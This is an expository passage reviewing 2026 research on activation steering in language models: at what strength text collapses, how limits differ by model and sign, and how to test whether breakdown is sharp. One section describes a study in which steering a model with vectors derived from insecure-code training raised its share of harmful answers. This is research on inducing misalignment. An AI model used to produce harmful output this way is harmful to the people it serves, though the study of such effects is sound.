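### Collapse relative to the length of the stream vector

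A feed-forward part contains thousands of units called neurons, and each one adds its own fixed vector to the stream. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, increased the contribution of one neuron at a time until the text collapsed. The natural yardstick is the ratio

$$g = \frac{t\,\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

where $v$ is the neuron's vector, $t$ the dose and $r$ the stream vector at that layer. At $g = 1$ the added vector is as long as the stream vector itself. The table gives the average ratio at which text collapsed, based on 24 random neurons per model in the main comparison. The last column gives the participation ratio, roughly the number of dimensions that share the stream vector's length.

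| Model | Ratio at collapse | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 18.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 184 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 1.1 |

The five Qwen and Llama models collapsed when the addition was about 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the stream vector. An addition of that size at a right angle to the vector turns it by about 54 to 59 degrees. Gemma collapsed after a turn of only 17 degrees. Liu attributes this to Gemma's participation ratio of 1.1, which means that a single dimension accounts for nearly all of the vector's length. If one coordinate were 100 and the others had a combined length of 20, an addition of 31 would be less than a third of the vector's length but longer than the other coordinates combined. Phi's ratio of 5.4 was also low but did not make it this fragile, so only an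 extremely low ratio seems to have that effect.

Under Liu's "control-window law", a neuron can change a behaviour coherently only if the behaviour changes at a smaller dose than the one that collapses the text. As Liu acknowledges, this is close to a definition. The useful part is the attempt to predict the collapse from the weights and one ordinary run. On 15 new neurons, the predicted limit was off by 0.14 on average, on a scale where 0 means the stream vector is at a right angle to the neuron's vector and 1 means it points the same way. Predictions of whether a neuron could control its behaviour at all were right for 11 of the 15, but always guessing "yes" would have been right for 10.

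The collapse curves of different models were scattered until Liu divided the dose by each model's average collapse ratio, which lined them up in one steep drop. Some of that agreement is automatic, since the division moves every model's average to 1. The steepness is more informative, because it shows that neurons within a model collapsed at similar ratios and over a short range.

Liu placed the collapse where the share of distinct word pairs in the output fell below 0.30. This score detects repetition but not scrambled words, so if a neuron causes scrambling first, the output breaks down earlier than measured.

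### Limits that depend on the model and the sign

Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, steered four models towards or away from agreeing with the user's mistaken beliefs. They added a vector at three neighbouring layers and tested ten strengths from −6 to 30, where negative strengths steered away from agreement. They called a setting healthy if at most 20% of its answers were degenerate, and crashed if at least 80% were degenerate under all five ways of presenting the user's history.

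| Model | Healthy | In between | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.5 to 2.5 | none tested | −6, and 6 or more |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.5 to 2.5 | −6 and 6 | 20 or more |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −6 to 30 | none | none |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −6 to 30 | none | none |

In Llama, more than 20% of answers were degenerate in each of the five conditions at −6, but in only three at +6. A map that covers only positive strengths would therefore overestimate how large a negative strength can be before the output breaks down.

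These results come from a coarse sweep, and bisection could locate the breakdown points much more precisely. Llama's output broke down somewhere between strengths of 6 and 20, and five halvings would narrow that range to a width of about 0.44. The strengths are also absolute lengths, so Qwen's output may have stayed coherent at 30 because its stream vectors are longer than Mistral's. Dividing each strength by the length of the model's stream vectors, as Liu did, would test this.

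Reaching the length limit was a poor sign of breakdown here. At strengths of 20 and above, 87% to 92% of Phi's answers reached the 512-token limit, but at 20, fewer than 2% were degenerate.

### When a measured effect rises and then falls

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B with vectors derived from training on insecure code. As they increased the strength, the share of harmful answers first rose and then fell, while the text degenerated. Their measure counts an answer only if it is both harmful and reasonably coherent, so it has to fall once most of the text is unreadable. Invented numbers show how such a peak can arise:

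| Strength | Coherent answers | Harmful share of the coherent answers | Harmful and coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 95% | 30% | 29% |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| 4 | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| 5 | 10% | 90% | 9% |

As the strength increases, the model becomes steadily more harmful and less coherent. The combined measure peaks at strength 3, but both trends continue steadily through that point. Such a peak is not evidence of a phase transition, which is an abrupt change like water freezing at a critical temperature. To find where the text breaks down, the experimenter has to plot the coherent share separately.

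### What would show a sharp boundary

Testing one output at each size of edit can't show that a boundary is sharp, because the output's label has to switch at some point even if the model's behavior changes gradually. The experimenter needs either many sampled outputs at each size or a score that can take intermediate values.

The transition should also be narrow for each individual prompt. Suppose the probability of degenerate text rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of 0.22 for every prompt, but the position of this boundary varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over all prompts takes about 1.3 to rise from 10% to 90%, six times as long, so the output appears to decline gradually. The shared strengths in McKenzie and colleagues' sweep suggest that averaging over directions has the same effect.

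Lining up the curves before averaging solves this, but it can make the boundary look sharper than it is. If the experimenter estimates each prompt's boundary from a few noisy samples and then centres the curve on that estimate, chance fluctuations line up too. It is safer to locate the boundary with half the samples and draw the curve from the other half.

The two-peaked scores that McKenzie and colleagues found are compatible with a sharp boundary, but they combine results from different prompts and random seeds. Each prompt may have been clearly above or below its own threshold, or the same prompt may have sometimes led to a good answer and sometimes to a derailed one. Sampling a single prompt repeatedly would distinguish these cases.

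If no outputs are degenerate at a perturbation size of 3 and all are at 4, the transition could be anywhere from extremely narrow to almost 1 wide. Testing at intervals of 0.1 and then 0.01 would show whether the transition still happens within one or two steps or spreads over many. The steps have to stay well above the scale at which rounding error dominates.

The boundary should also appear with a different detector, because a fixed limit can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a text's mean log-probability falls steadily from −3 to −7 as the size grows from 2 to 4. A filter with a limit of −5 would label everything below 3 coherent and everything above it degenerate. A loop detector might put the change at 3.6. If the model changes abruptly, the raw scores behind both detectors should jump at nearly the same size.
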